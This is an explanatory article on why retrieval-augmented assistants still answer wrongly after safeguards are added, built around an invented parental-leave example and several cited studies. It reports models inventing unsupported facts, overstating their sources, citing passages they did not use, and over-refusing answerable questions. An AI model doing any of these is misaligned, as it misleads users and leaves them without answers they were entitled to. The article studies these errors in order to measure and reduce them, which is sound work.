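# Errors that persist in retrieval-augmented assistants after safeguards are added, and how to classify them

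## How a retrieval-augmented assistant answers, and what a residual error is

A retrieval-augmented assistant answers questions by searching a document collection or the web and having a language model write an answer from the results. Engineers usually call the technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that dates from 2020. A language model on its own can draw only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which leaves out a company's internal documents and anything newer than the training data. Retrieval gives the model access to this missing information and lets the assistant cite sources that readers can check.

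The lookup reduces the number of invented facts, but it adds several steps, each of which can fail. Developers respond by adding safeguards, meaning any measures intended to reduce errors, from a changed search method to a rule about when to decline to answer. Some errors persist despite these safeguards, and the safeguards themselves cause a few new ones.

### One question through the pipeline

In this invented case, a company's 2024 staff handbook sets parental leave at 12 weeks, and its 2026 handbook sets it at 16. Both extend the leave to part-time staff in a short paragraph further down, and neither names the person who approves it. The 2024 handbook is still in the collection. In October 2026 an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave there are, whether part-time staff get it and who approves it. A good answer would be that leave is 16 weeks, that part-time staff get it, and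 that the handbooks don't name an approver.

Work on that answer begins long before the employee types a question. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) describe three systems at Deakin University. They distinguish an index process, which usually runs while engineers build the system, from a query process, which runs each time someone asks a question. In the index process, software cuts every document into chunks, pieces small enough to search and to pass to the model. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database stores the chunks and their numbers.

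If chunks are too small, some questions become unanswerable, and if they are too long, irrelevant text gets into the answers. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's hosted search service, is 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring chunks. Overlap helps when a cut falls in the middle of a thought, but it cannot always keep a statement together with the words that identify its subject. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of the kind that companies use and examined its wrong answers. One was to a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the reason referred to the Philippines only as "the country", and the retriever, the part that looks for candidate chunks, gave it a low score.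 The handbook's paragraph on part-time staff could also get a low score if it reads "the same entitlement applies to part-time contracts" and the heading "Parental leave" ended up in the previous chunk.

The index can also be incomplete. It may omit a leave table that someone pasted into the handbook as a picture. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older interface that the company scheduled to close in August 2026, lists images inside documents among the things the tool could not yet read.

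Many systems first have a language model rewrite the question for searching, filling in context from earlier turns of the conversation. The retriever then embeds the rewritten question and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. OpenAI illustrates the benefit of matching by meaning with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but gets a semantic similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words but gets 28%. But similarity of meaning is a poor guide to which of two handbooks is in force, because their leave paragraphs may differ by a single number and so score almost the same.

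Multi-part questions are also hard for this step, because a single search has to find passages for every part. Leung and colleagues describe a question about the financing of two companies where the top-ranked chunks all concerned only one of them. In the handbook example, passages on the number of weeks could fill the top results and leave out the paragraph on part-time staff.

The reranker, a second model, then scores each candidate chunk against the question and passes on only the best ones. This step can discard evidence that the system had already found. When asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence, Leung and colleagues' pipeline retrieved the chunk with the eight-year sentence, ranked it below the cut-off and named the defendant with four years. If the reranker passes on only the 2024 paragraph, the answer is written without evidence that the handbooks conflict.

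The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the question and the surviving chunks. If these include both leave paragraphs, it may write 12 weeks, 16 weeks, or a blend such as "12 to 16 weeks depending on your contract". Barnett and colleagues name noise and contradictory information as the typical reasons why a model fails to extract an answer that is present in the text it receives. When the approver is missing, the generator may fill the gap with something plausible, such as "your line manager", or treat the missing information as a negative answer. When Leung and colleagues asked how much one company had raised in December 2018, which the documents did not cover, the response was that the company had raised no funds that month. The equivalent here would be "no approval is needed", which could cause the employee real trouble.

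Last, the assistant attaches citations. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes three ways of doing this: the model writes citations along with the answer, it selects the evidence first and writes from that, or a separate step looks for matching sources afterwards. The paper also distinguishes response failures, where no combination of the documents supports the answer, from citation failures, where the documents support the answer but the cited evidence is incomplete. Graders tend to lump the two together. An example of a citation failure is when the assistant correctly tells the employee that part-time staff get 16 weeks but cites only the paragraph with the number.

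A citation can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If a model still gave the original fact, it must have relied on parametric knowledge. All but the smallest models tested attached citations to such claims about as readily as to claims that did come from the passages.

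An error at an early step can cause errors at later ones. If a document is split badly, the retriever can miss the relevant chunk, and the model then generates an answer without the information it needs. The employee sees only that answer. Annotators for Leung and colleagues therefore recorded the earliest stage at which something had gone wrong, which is one of several ways to classify errors.

### Grounded and true

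Suppose only the 2024 paragraph reaches the generator, and the assistant answers "12 weeks" with a correct citation. The answer is grounded, meaning the supplied documents support it, but it is false.

The standard test for the first property comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". "According to the 2024 handbook, parental leave is 12 weeks" passes this test. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the statement and the quality of the source to other measures. They did require a time at which to interpret *s*, and a careful hearer might refuse to affirm a statement about leave in October 2026 based on a 2024 handbook. But the hearer can raise that objection only if they can see the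 year, and a chunk from the middle of the handbook may not show it.

Two later works treat this kind of mistake as a class of its own. One of them, *Verified Misguidance* (2026), scored separately whether an answer reported its source faithfully and whether the source was suitable. A model could do well on the first score and badly on the second.

*GT-FENG* (2026) checks whether wrong answers match documented rules for another time, jurisdiction or definition. The wrong answer "12 weeks" matches such a rule because it was correct in 2024.

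Conversely, an assistant can give a correct answer that the retrieved document does not contain. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) call this a "lucky guess" in *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. If the generator received only the 2024 paragraph and still wrote "16 weeks", perhaps because that figure is common in its training data, the employee would get a correct answer that the paragraph does not support.

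### Where safeguards act

Many safeguards act on the search. Hybrid retrieval runs a keyword search beside the embedding search and merges the two rankings, which helps with exact terms such as the name of a form. Query decomposition splits a multi-part question and searches for each part separately, so the paragraph on part-time staff is no longer ranked against the paragraphs on weeks. Reranking is a stage of the pipeline, but it also counts as a safeguard because a pipeline can run without it. Hosted services now bundle these measures. For example, the search tool in OpenAI's older guide rewrites queries, splits complex ones, combines both kinds of search and reranks the results by default. Developers can also filter by date if the dates are recorded.

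The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt. The developer tells the model to use only the supplied passages, to cite them and to state when they do not settle a point. Nothing forces the model to comply, and Barnett and colleagues saw a model fail to follow even a request for a table or a list.

Other safeguards check the finished answer against the supplied text. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that flags unsupported statements and can optionally rewrite them to match the source. In one example, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the draft answer is 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." It omits the date, even though the customer asked for the current rate. Microsoft advises users to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which the check cannot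 do for them.

Refusal rules determine when the assistant abstains, meaning that it declines to answer all or part of a question. A rule might apply when no chunk reaches a minimum relevance score, or when a second model rates the evidence as insufficient. For the handbook question, it is useful for the assistant to abstain only on who the approver is and answer the rest.

The remaining place to intervene is the upkeep of the documents. Someone can withdraw the 2024 handbook or mark it as superseded, and add the approver's name to the current one, because better search can't find a name that nobody has written down. OpenAI warns that search results may still include content from a file for a short period after it is removed.

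### What makes an error residual

A residual error is an error that an assistant still makes with a stated safeguard in place, including any that the safeguard itself causes. The term means little without the name of the safeguard, the set of questions and a date.

The same wrong answer can be a residual error in one assistant and impossible in another, depending on their safeguards. The answer "12 weeks" passes a groundedness check because the paragraph it cites supports it. If the company had withdrawn the old handbook, the assistant would have had no such paragraph to cite.

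Leung and colleagues ran their pipeline on two sets of questions. One drew on documents from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and the other on Wikipedia passages that people had already prepared as self-contained paragraphs. Errors from splitting documents in the wrong places appeared only in the first set, so a developer could not use the second to test whether a new chunking method reduces them.

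A test result needs a date, which is easy to forget. The answer "12 weeks" became wrong when the 2026 handbook took effect, even though the software had not changed. The software can also change without any action by the operator. OpenAI's older guide offers a setting that always uses the latest available reranker, which can change the order of the chunks. Barnett and colleagues concluded that validating such a system is feasible only in operation. That seems too strong, since tests before launch do find errors, but their results can become outdated.

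Residual errors arise in three ways. First, the safeguard may fail to prevent the error. For example, the developer instructs the model to use only the handbooks, but the model still names the line manager as approver.

The switch to hybrid retrieval may instead have uncovered an existing error. Suppose the retriever used to find neither leave paragraph, so the assistant replied that it had no information. After the switch, the retriever finds both, and the generator picks 12. The generator might have picked 12 before the switch too, if it had received both paragraphs.

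A safeguard can also cause the error. Suppose the generator correctly writes "16 weeks", but the developer has passed only the 2024 paragraph to the answer checker. A checker that works as Microsoft describes would flag 16 as unsupported and could change it to 12. Search settings can also cause errors, and OpenAI notes that a higher relevance threshold may exclude useful results. A refusal rule that rejects the whole question because the approver is missing produces over-refusal, which means abstaining when evidence is available, as it is here for two of the three parts.

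To tell these apart, a developer can run the same question with the safeguard on and off, keep everything else fixed, and log the chunks at each step. If the answer is wrong only with the safeguard on, the safeguard probably caused the error. If it is wrong both times, the developer has to check the log to see whether the original fault persisted or a later one took its place. One pair of runs may not be enough, because a generator can give different answers to the same prompt. The effort is worthwhile because a remedy for one kind of error can make another more likely. A stricter checker might catch the invented line manager, but it would also be more likely to turn 16 into 12.

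### Who decides that an answer is wrong

A judge model is a language model that grades or classifies another model's answers, following written instructions and often with access to the documents or a reference answer. It makes grading large numbers of answers practical, but it also makes mistakes. Buchmann and Gurevych designed their benchmark to work without one because judge models are less accurate on complex cases.

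The judge's instructions matter as much as the model used as the judge. *RankJudge* (2026) instructs its judge to count reasonable inferences from several passages as grounded, and to skip claims that something is absent unless the text contradicts them. A judge that followed these instructions would give the assistant no credit for saying that the handbooks name no approver, although that is the only correct reply to a third of the employee's question. The judge in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) sorts claims more finely, into supported, unsupported, contradicted and unverifiable, which would at least separate the invented line manager from a misquoted number of weeks.

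Researchers usually report how well two labellers agree, whether the labels come from people or from a judge model. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, one annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 81.7% of items. Kappa was only 0.637 because the two labels were about equally common, so chance alone would have produced roughly 50% agreement.

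## What theory says about errors that better components cannot remove

A developer can predict some residual errors before grading any answers. The four arguments below use only probability and geometry, so they apply to any assistant that meets their assumptions. Real assistants may not meet these assumptions, and researchers still disagree about whether they meet those of the geometric argument.

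### Errors with and without the evidence

An assistant can give a wrong answer although it retrieved the evidence, or because it missed the evidence. Li and colleagues turned this division into a formula. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer, *e* the generator's error rate on those questions, and *m* its error rate on the rest. Then

total error rate = *r* × *e* + (1 − *r*) × *m*

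They split *e* further into extraction errors, where the generator picks the wrong part of the text, and hallucination errors, where its answer is not in the text. *m* is below 100% only because of lucky guesses.

Suppose the generator gets 5% of questions wrong with the evidence and 60% without it, and a better retriever raises retrieval success from 90% to 98%.

| Retrieval success | Wrong with the evidence | Wrong without it | Total error rate | Generator's share of errors |
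|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 43% |
| 98% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 6.1% | 80% |

Total errors fall by about two fifths. Errors made when the generator has the evidence become slightly more common, because it now receives the evidence for more questions and still gets 5% of those wrong. A developer who looked only at the last column might conclude that the upgrade had damaged the generator. Error counts from real repairs can show how large such shifts are in practice. Improving the retriever further would help little here, since even perfect retrieval would leave an error rate of 5%.

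The calculation assumes that *e* and *m* stay the same after the upgrade, which is doubtful. The questions for which only the better retriever finds evidence may also be harder to answer. If the generator gets 20% of them wrong, the new total is 7.3%. Extraction errors also depend on the text around the answer. Li and colleagues compared two retrieval set-ups that shared much of their text, and each avoided roughly 30% of the extraction errors that the other made. A retriever that finds more evidence by passing on more chunks could therefore raise *e*.

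The formula also assumes a single-hop question with exactly one correct answer. It doesn't fit the question of who approves parental leave, because the handbooks leave that open and the formula gives no credit for correctly abstaining. The trade-off between answering and abstaining needs to be tested separately.

### Several parts in one question

If an assistant answers each part of a question correctly with probability *p*, and the parts fail independently, it answers all *n* parts correctly with probability *pⁿ*. This means 86% of three-part answers are fully correct when accuracy on each part is 95%, and 66% of four-part answers are when it is 90%. For the assistant in the table, the better retriever would raise the share of fully correct three-part answers from 72% to 83%. Reaching 95% would require about 98.3% accuracy on each part.

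The parts of a question are rarely independent. However they depend on each other, the rate of fully correct answers is at most the accuracy of the least accurate part and at least 100% minus the sum of the parts' error rates. With three parts that are each 95% accurate, the rate is between 85% and 95%. With four parts that are each 90% accurate, it is between 60% and 90%. Assuming independence gives figures near the bottom of both ranges.

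Where an assistant falls in the range depends on whether its errors on the three parts of a question occur together. If one paragraph answers all three parts, the retriever finds everything or nothing, so the errors coincide and the rate is closer to 95%. If evidence for one part crowds out evidence for another, the rate moves towards 85%. The average accuracy per part is 95% in both cases, so a test that reports only this average doesn't show the difference.

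Taking the 95% from single-question tests is also risky, because combining questions may lower the accuracy on each part, and only tests with multi-part questions can measure by how much. In a multi-hop question, the second lookup depends on the first, so the second probability has to be the chance that the second lookup succeeds given that the first did. If both probabilities are 95%, the chance that both lookups succeed is about 90%.

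Better components raise *p*, but the rate still falls with every part added. Abstaining only on the parts without evidence limits the damage.

### How many combinations one vector can reach

A single search for a multi-part question may have to return passages that have little in common. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that there is a limit on which combinations of passages an embedding-based search can return.

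The limit concerns single-vector search, where each question and each document has a single embedding, a vector of *d* numbers (its dimension). The system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score, and returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. Suppose that a collection has *n* documents and that for every possible set of *k* documents some question vector puts exactly that set on top. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring wanted document always beats the highest-scoring unwanted one by at least 2γ. Then

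*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents.

The proof is a packing argument. All the vectors have length 1, and two question vectors that retrieve different sets with this gap must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* of these smaller balls, so the search can return at most that many different sets.

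With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for sets of 2, 52 for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. An assistant that fetches ten chunks therefore usually has many more dimensions than this minimum, although real models may need far more than the minimum.

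The result depends on how much higher a relevant document must score than the others. If any difference is enough, however tiny, 2*k* + 1 dimensions suffice for any number of documents, as S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*. Each document can be represented as a point on a line, and each question as a curve that is above zero at its *k* relevant documents and below zero at the others. Such a curve needs to cross zero at most 2*k* times, and a polynomial with 2*k* + 1 coefficients can do that.

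The construction is useless in practice because it needs almost unlimited precision. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated that the margin it guarantees for 50,000 documents and sets of two is about 10⁻²⁰, which rounding would erase. But they also proved that a dimension proportional to *k* times the logarithm of *n* is enough for nearly the largest margin that any number of dimensions allows. A collection can therefore grow very large before geometry alone prevents good retrieval.

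Weller and colleagues also estimated the limit for sets of two documents by experiment. They dropped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test answers. Extrapolating from small collections, they put the limit for 1,024 dimensions at about 4 million documents. When Bangachev and colleagues trained such vectors with a different objective, the vectors needed close to the theoretical minimum of 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The extrapolated limits therefore seem to reflect the training method more than the geometry. Weller and colleagues note that developers almost never use this second objective for text embeddings because it performs worse there.

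### LIMIT and the replies to it

To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 invented profiles listing what each person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two profiles answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them.

The task is trivial for a person, but the best single-vector model placed only 18.9% of the relevant profiles among its first 100 results. A multi-vector model, which stores a vector for every token and matches each question token to its closest counterpart in the document, reached 54.8%. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, reached 93.6%. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports a rerun in which the methods ranked in the same order.

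A shortage of dimensions can't explain these scores. On a small version with only the 46 relevant profiles, directly adjusted vectors needed 12 dimensions. The best real model had 4,096 and placed only 54.3% of the relevant profiles in its top two. Weller and colleagues take this as a sign of other weaknesses.

S and colleagues attribute the poor results on LIMIT to unfamiliar material, since embedding models rarely see long lists of unrelated likes in training. After they trained a model on part of LIMIT, it placed about 40% of the relevant profiles in its first ten results on the remaining questions, up from about 1%. Weller and colleagues had reached at most 2.8% with similar training, but their training questions used different attributes from the test questions. Some of the larger gain may come from learning which 46 profiles are ever relevant, which alone would give about 22%. That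 probably doesn't explain all of it, because training on another dataset of the same type gave 39%. The training also lowered the model's recall (the share of relevant documents found) in the first 100 results on MS MARCO, a widely used search benchmark, from 63% to 38%.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the geometry from the model more directly. They left the document vectors unchanged and used the known answers to compute a good vector for each question. These vectors gave a recall of 95% or more on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT. Trained models, which receive only the question's wording, rarely exceeded 50%. The document vectors therefore allowed correct retrieval, but the models produced the wrong vectors for the questions. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task that a small network could solve perfectly but that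 a broad class of training methods could not learn in any practical time. It is unknown whether employees' questions resemble that task.

The replies do not refute the theorem, but they make LIMIT weak evidence that it affects assistants in practice. LIMIT is better evidence that today's single-vector models handle lists of unrelated facts badly, which matters for a staff handbook or a product catalogue. Retrieval also gets harder as collections grow. When S and colleagues mixed about a million unrelated passages into a set of scientific documents, single-vector recall in the first ten results fell by roughly 20%.

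Changing the type of search helps but has drawbacks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that multi-vector search can represent some patterns of relevance far more compactly than single-vector search. These patterns combine several conditions, each with alternatives, as when a shopper wants a jacket that is red or blue and also waterproof or insulated. As the number of conditions increases, the single vector's dimension has to grow exponentially, while the multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. On a shopping benchmark built from this idea, multi-vector models still did about twice as well after both kinds had trained on the task. *NeoMME* (2026) notes that multi-vector storage grows with the number of tokens, that scoring takes more computation, and that the proofs don't establish an advantage on every task.

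Keyword search depends on the question and the documents sharing words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes in the small version with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, while the score of one of the embedding models dropped by 38.9%. Hybrid retrieval should therefore cover more cases than either method alone, though both could fail on a question that paraphrases the documents and also needs an unusual combination of them. Query decomposition avoids the need to retrieve that combination with a single query.

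### Two documents and nothing to tell them apart

Even perfect retrieval can't settle a disagreement between sources if nothing in the text shows which one is correct. Suppose the generator receives two equally credible, undated passages, one giving 12 weeks of parental leave and the other 16. The same passages could come from a company where 12 is correct or from one where 16 is, so whichever number a rule picks, it will be wrong for one of those companies. A more capable model has the same problem, because the deciding fact is missing from its input.

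Choosing at random doesn't help. If the assistant picks 12 with probability *q*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *q* in the first company and *q* in the second, and at least one of these is 50% or more. If such conflicts affect 2% of all questions and each side is right equally often, picking a side lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

The argument assumes that exactly one passage is right, that the assistant must choose, and that it has no other information. Partial information reduces the error without removing it. If the higher figure was the current one in 80% of past conflicts, always choosing it would still have been wrong in the other 20%. Counting the passages that support each figure can also mislead, because five passages may all be copies of one outdated handbook.

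In practice, the pipeline often creates the tie, because chunking can separate a paragraph from its handbook's year. If the developer attaches the year to every chunk, the generator can distinguish the passages. But the year resolves the tie only when the newer document replaces the older one. A draft from 2026 does not override an approved policy from 2024, so the assistant may also need each document's status and issuer.

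Without such information, the assistant can still report both figures and the source of each. That answer is correct in either company, although the employee then has to find out which handbook applies. Finding out whether assistants answer this way requires tests with conflicting documents.

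## Controlled tests with multi-part questions

Researchers test how assistants handle combined questions by writing questions with several parts or steps, controlling which documents the assistant receives, and checking how much of each question the answer addresses.

### Parallel parts and chains

The three parts of the employee's question about parental leave are parallel, because the assistant can look up each one without knowing the answers to the others. In a multi-hop question, the assistant needs the answer to one part before it can look up the next. For example, to find out who approves leave in the department that runs payroll, it first has to identify the department.

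The difference determines how a system can split the question. In *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026), a language model writes all the sub-questions at once if the question compares two named things, but writes them one at a time if a later lookup needs a name that only an earlier one can supply. The splitting instructions in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) similarly distinguish "multi-aspect" from "multi-step" questions, and leave single-focus questions unsplit.

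When a question has parallel parts, the search often misses some of them because passages on one part crowd out the others. *Search for Coverage* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how embedding models are trained. The usual training data pairs each question with a short answer, which pulls the question and its relevant passages into a narrow region, so the top results tend to repeat the same facts. *AtomicRAG* (2026) adds that a compound question makes the retriever match a blend of several needs. *A Domain-Aware Pipeline for Structured Extraction and Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) used a set of 100 questions about superconductivity research. For questions that compare several documents, recall in the first five results was only 20%, and hybrid retrieval raised it to 30%.

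The generator can also skip part of a question even when it has the evidence to answer it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated answers about scholarly papers, and all ten found incomplete answers without being primed to look for them.

Assistants can also merge facts about two entities, or give one entity a fact that belongs to the other. In the superconductivity test, one set-up gave only 16 answers and otherwise abstained. All 16 were grounded, but only 4 matched the reference answer. Wrong answers arose when the passage was genuine but concerned a different sample, compound or transition.

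If the documents don't cover part of the question at all, the generator may guess. All these errors can also occur in chained questions, where a wrong answer at one hop also misdirects the next search.

### A test that scores each part

Most tests with missing evidence grade abstention on the question as a whole, which hides how the assistant handled each part. Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored the parts separately.

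The study uses five scenarios from UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. Mohammadi wrote six versions of the reference material for each scenario. Three versions cover one part each, one covers parts one and two, one covers parts one and three, and one covers all three. The resulting 30 cases contain 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered parts.

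He designed the incomplete versions to make a false inference likely. For a question about the UK's health surcharge, one version includes the facts that visa applicants must pay it and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but omits what the payment buys. The model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family, which the text doesn't support.

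Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, received the material in the prompt, without a retriever. They answered each case five times, which gave 150 answers and 450 parts per run. In the default condition, the prompt only identified the model as an advisory assistant and the material as its reference. In the other condition, Mohammadi added one sentence instructing the model to answer only from the material and to identify any part the material didn't cover.

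A judge model, again Claude Haiku 4.5, then gave each part a verdict. A covered part could be judged a correct answer, an answer with an added unsupported claim, or unnecessary withholding. An uncovered part could be judged correct withholding or an unsupported claim. Refusals on safety or policy grounds had their own verdict and didn't count towards the error rates, because a model that refuses a lot would otherwise look careful. Silence about an uncovered part counted as withholding, but "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counted as a claim. An added claim counted against the model even if it was true.

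Mohammadi later had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same answers. The table gives its verdicts in brackets.

| | Haiku, default | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, default | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% (85%) | 0% (2%) | 90% (93%) | 6% (9%) |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% (56%) | 2% (17%) | 26% (41%) | 8% (19%) |
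| Covered parts withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Parts handled correctly | 54% (30%) | 99% (90%) | 44% (32%) | 87% (81%) |

By default, both models filled most of the gaps from parametric knowledge. Adding a one-sentence instruction almost stopped this, whichever model did the judging. Mohammadi concludes that the default figures reflect how a model behaves without instructions on how to use the material, not an inability to leave gaps unfilled. With the instruction, however, Llama withheld 7% of the parts it could have answered.

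Haiku's 0% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 40 uncovered parts, and a true rate of up to about 7% would be compatible with seeing no errors in that many. Mohammadi gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0%, but his method resamples the observed cases, so it can't produce an error that never occurred. Haiku's default rate also varied by topic, from 40% in a scenario about family members' rights to 97% in one about automating job applications.

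These rates are per part, but the user needs all three parts to be right. With the instruction, Llama got 87% of parts right, so between 61% and 87% of its whole answers were free of errors, depending on how often errors fell in the same answer.

Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the source. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No", and "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became "you need explicit consent". The assistant also gave 6.5 as the required score, although the source gave it as the requirement for most programmes. A student with a 6.0 might not apply to a programme that would have accepted that score. This kind of error is hard to notice because the number is in the source and only the word "most" is missing.

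### How far to trust the judge

Strengthened answers are also hard to grade. Mohammadi labelled three random samples, each with ten answers (30 parts), without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, he and the judge agreed on 28 of the 30 parts (kappa 0.89). Both disagreements were about answers that contained an added claim, which the rubric did not yet have a verdict for.

After he introduced that verdict, agreement fell to 18 of 30 (kappa 0.45). Of the twelve disagreements, five were his own mistakes, three were added claims that the judge had clearly missed, and four were borderline. He then wrote rules for the borderline cases, under which advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact, and changing "may" to "will" also counts as a claim. In the third round, he agreed with Haiku on 20 parts (kappa 0.52) and with Sonnet on 22 (kappa 0.61).

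Mohammadi and the judge could both easily tell whether a part had an answer, but they struggled to tell a faithful answer from a slightly strengthened one. The first rubric didn't require that distinction, so the fall from 0.89 doesn't mean that the judge became worse. An answer checker would have the same difficulty deciding whether to flag a missing "most".

With the instruction in place, switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the measured rate of added claims from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama, on the same answers. By default, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more parts correctly than Llama when Haiku was the judge (95% interval 1 to 19), but 2 points fewer when Sonnet was (−11 to 8). The second interval includes zero, so the test can't show which model did better. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it also judged Llama's more leniently than Sonnet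 did, and the data can't show how much of the effect is favouritism.

Mohammadi also tried RAGAS faithfulness, a standard metric that measures the share of an answer's statements that the supplied text supports. He applied it to 20 of the answers he had labelled by hand and treated any score below 1 as a sign of an unsupported claim. All 20 scored below 1, including 5 that he had found to be clean. The metric therefore matched his labels on 15 of the 20, but so would flagging every answer regardless of its content, and its kappa is 0. No other cut-off separated the clean answers from the rest. RAGAS counts statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported, which penalises an assistant for correctly reporting a gap. It also counts advice and arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported.

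The study has considerable limits. One person wrote the cases, the reference material, the rubric and the hand labels. He tested two models, one of which was also the main judge, and both judges come from the same model family. Haiku scored close to 100% with the instruction, so the cases are too easy to compare strong models. The instruction's effect is still credible because it is very large and both judges found it. The exact rate of strengthened answers is much less certain.

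Mohammadi ran each case several times because earlier results had not been repeatable. With the models' randomness set to zero, nine out of ten runs of one case gave the same verdict on one day, but all three runs six days later gave the opposite verdict. A single run can therefore mislead even when the results look stable.

### Coverage and nuggets

The users in Mohammadi's cases spell out the parts of their question, but many users do not. A full answer to "Why are gas prices spiking?", which Ju and colleagues take from a set of real search queries, needs facts about supply, demand and taxes that the user never mentions. To grade answers to such questions, researchers list the separate facts that a full answer needs, called nuggets, and count how many appear in the retrieved documents or in the answer.

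*CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. A related method for grading summaries weights each fact by how many human summarizers included it.

Two common measures are subtopic recall and α-nDCG. Subtopic recall is the share of nuggets that appear anywhere in the top results. α-nDCG also depends on the order of the results. A document earns credit for each nugget it contains, but it earns less if higher-ranked documents already contain that nugget, and less the lower it ranks.

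CoverageBench converts seven existing collections to a common format, with 334 questions in total. The average number of nuggets (pieces of information a full answer needs) ranges from 6 to 30 per question across the collections. The best of six search set-ups, an embedding search followed by a reranker, found an average of 70% of the nuggets in its first 20 results. One collection lowers this average because its nuggets are attributes such as world regions, not facts. Without it, the average is 80%, so the first 20 results still miss about a fifth of the nuggets.

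Ordinary relevance scores can miss such gaps. On one collection, adding a reranker left the relevance score almost unchanged, at 0.821 compared with 0.819, but lowered subtopic recall from 84% to 79%. The reranker had replaced some documents with others that were just as relevant but repeated the same facts.

The coverage figures are approximate because a judge model decided which documents contain which nuggets in several of the collections. Samuel and colleagues compared the model's labels with human relevance labels on one collection, counting a document as relevant if the model found any nugget in it. The model found 90% of the documents that people had marked as relevant, but people had marked only 69% of the documents it selected.

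### Splitting the question

In query decomposition, a language model first rewrites the question as self-contained sub-questions. "Who approves it?" has to become "Who approves parental leave?", because the retriever receives each sub-question on its own. The retriever then produces a ranking for each sub-question, the system merges the rankings, and the generator receives the top of the merged list.

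Merging the rankings for the sub-questions can undo the benefit of searching for each one separately. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a document 1/(*k* + rank) points for each ranking in which it appears and adds up the points. Suppose *k* is 60, a common choice, and a general page about parental leave comes tenth in all three rankings. It gets 3/70, or 0.043 points. A passage that comes first for the sub-question about the approver and appears in no other ranking gets 1/61, or 0.016 points, so the general page ranks higher even if it doesn't answer any of the sub-questions properly. Taking the top result from each ranking in turn avoids this, but it gives a badly written sub-question as many places in the merged list as a good one.

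Ju and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write ten sub-questions for each question, then tested three ways of merging the resulting rankings. Without sub-questions, their retriever's first ten results contained 55%, 58% and 52% of the nuggets on three collections. With sub-questions and reciprocal rank fusion, they contained 58%, 57% and 50%, and the other two merging methods did worse. Reciprocal rank fusion reached 66%, 77% and 68% with the sub-questions supplied with the collections, but the grading is based on those same sub-questions.

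Splitting can therefore help a lot, but only if the sub-questions match what a full answer needs. The test requests were for broad reports, so the model had to guess which aspects to cover. The employee's question already lists its parts, so splitting it well should be much easier.

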